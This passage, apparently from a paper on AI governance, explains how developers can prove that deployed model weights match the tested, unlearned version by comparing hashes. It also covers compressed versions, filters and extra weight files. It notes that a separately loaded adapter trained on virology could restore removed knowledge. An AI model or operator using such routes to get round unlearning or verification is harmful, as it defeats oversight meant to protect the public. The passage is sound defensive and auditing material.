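The developer also has to show that the model it tested is the one its customers use. It can do this by comparing the hash of the approved weights with the hash of the weights on every server, as engineers do with ordinary programs. This would reveal any server that still had the weights from before unlearning.

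Compressing the weights changes the hash and can undo unlearning, so each compressed version needs its own test and approved hash. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat their certificates as invalid after any change to the released model.

Besides the main weights, the approved list should cover any filters, settings that turn modules on, and small sets of extra weights that a company may load from separate files. An extra set trained on virology could restore the model's knowledge of the subject without changing the main file. Outsiders usually can't check any of these files on a company's private servers, so they have to trust either the company's report or secure hardware that calculates the hashes and signs the result.
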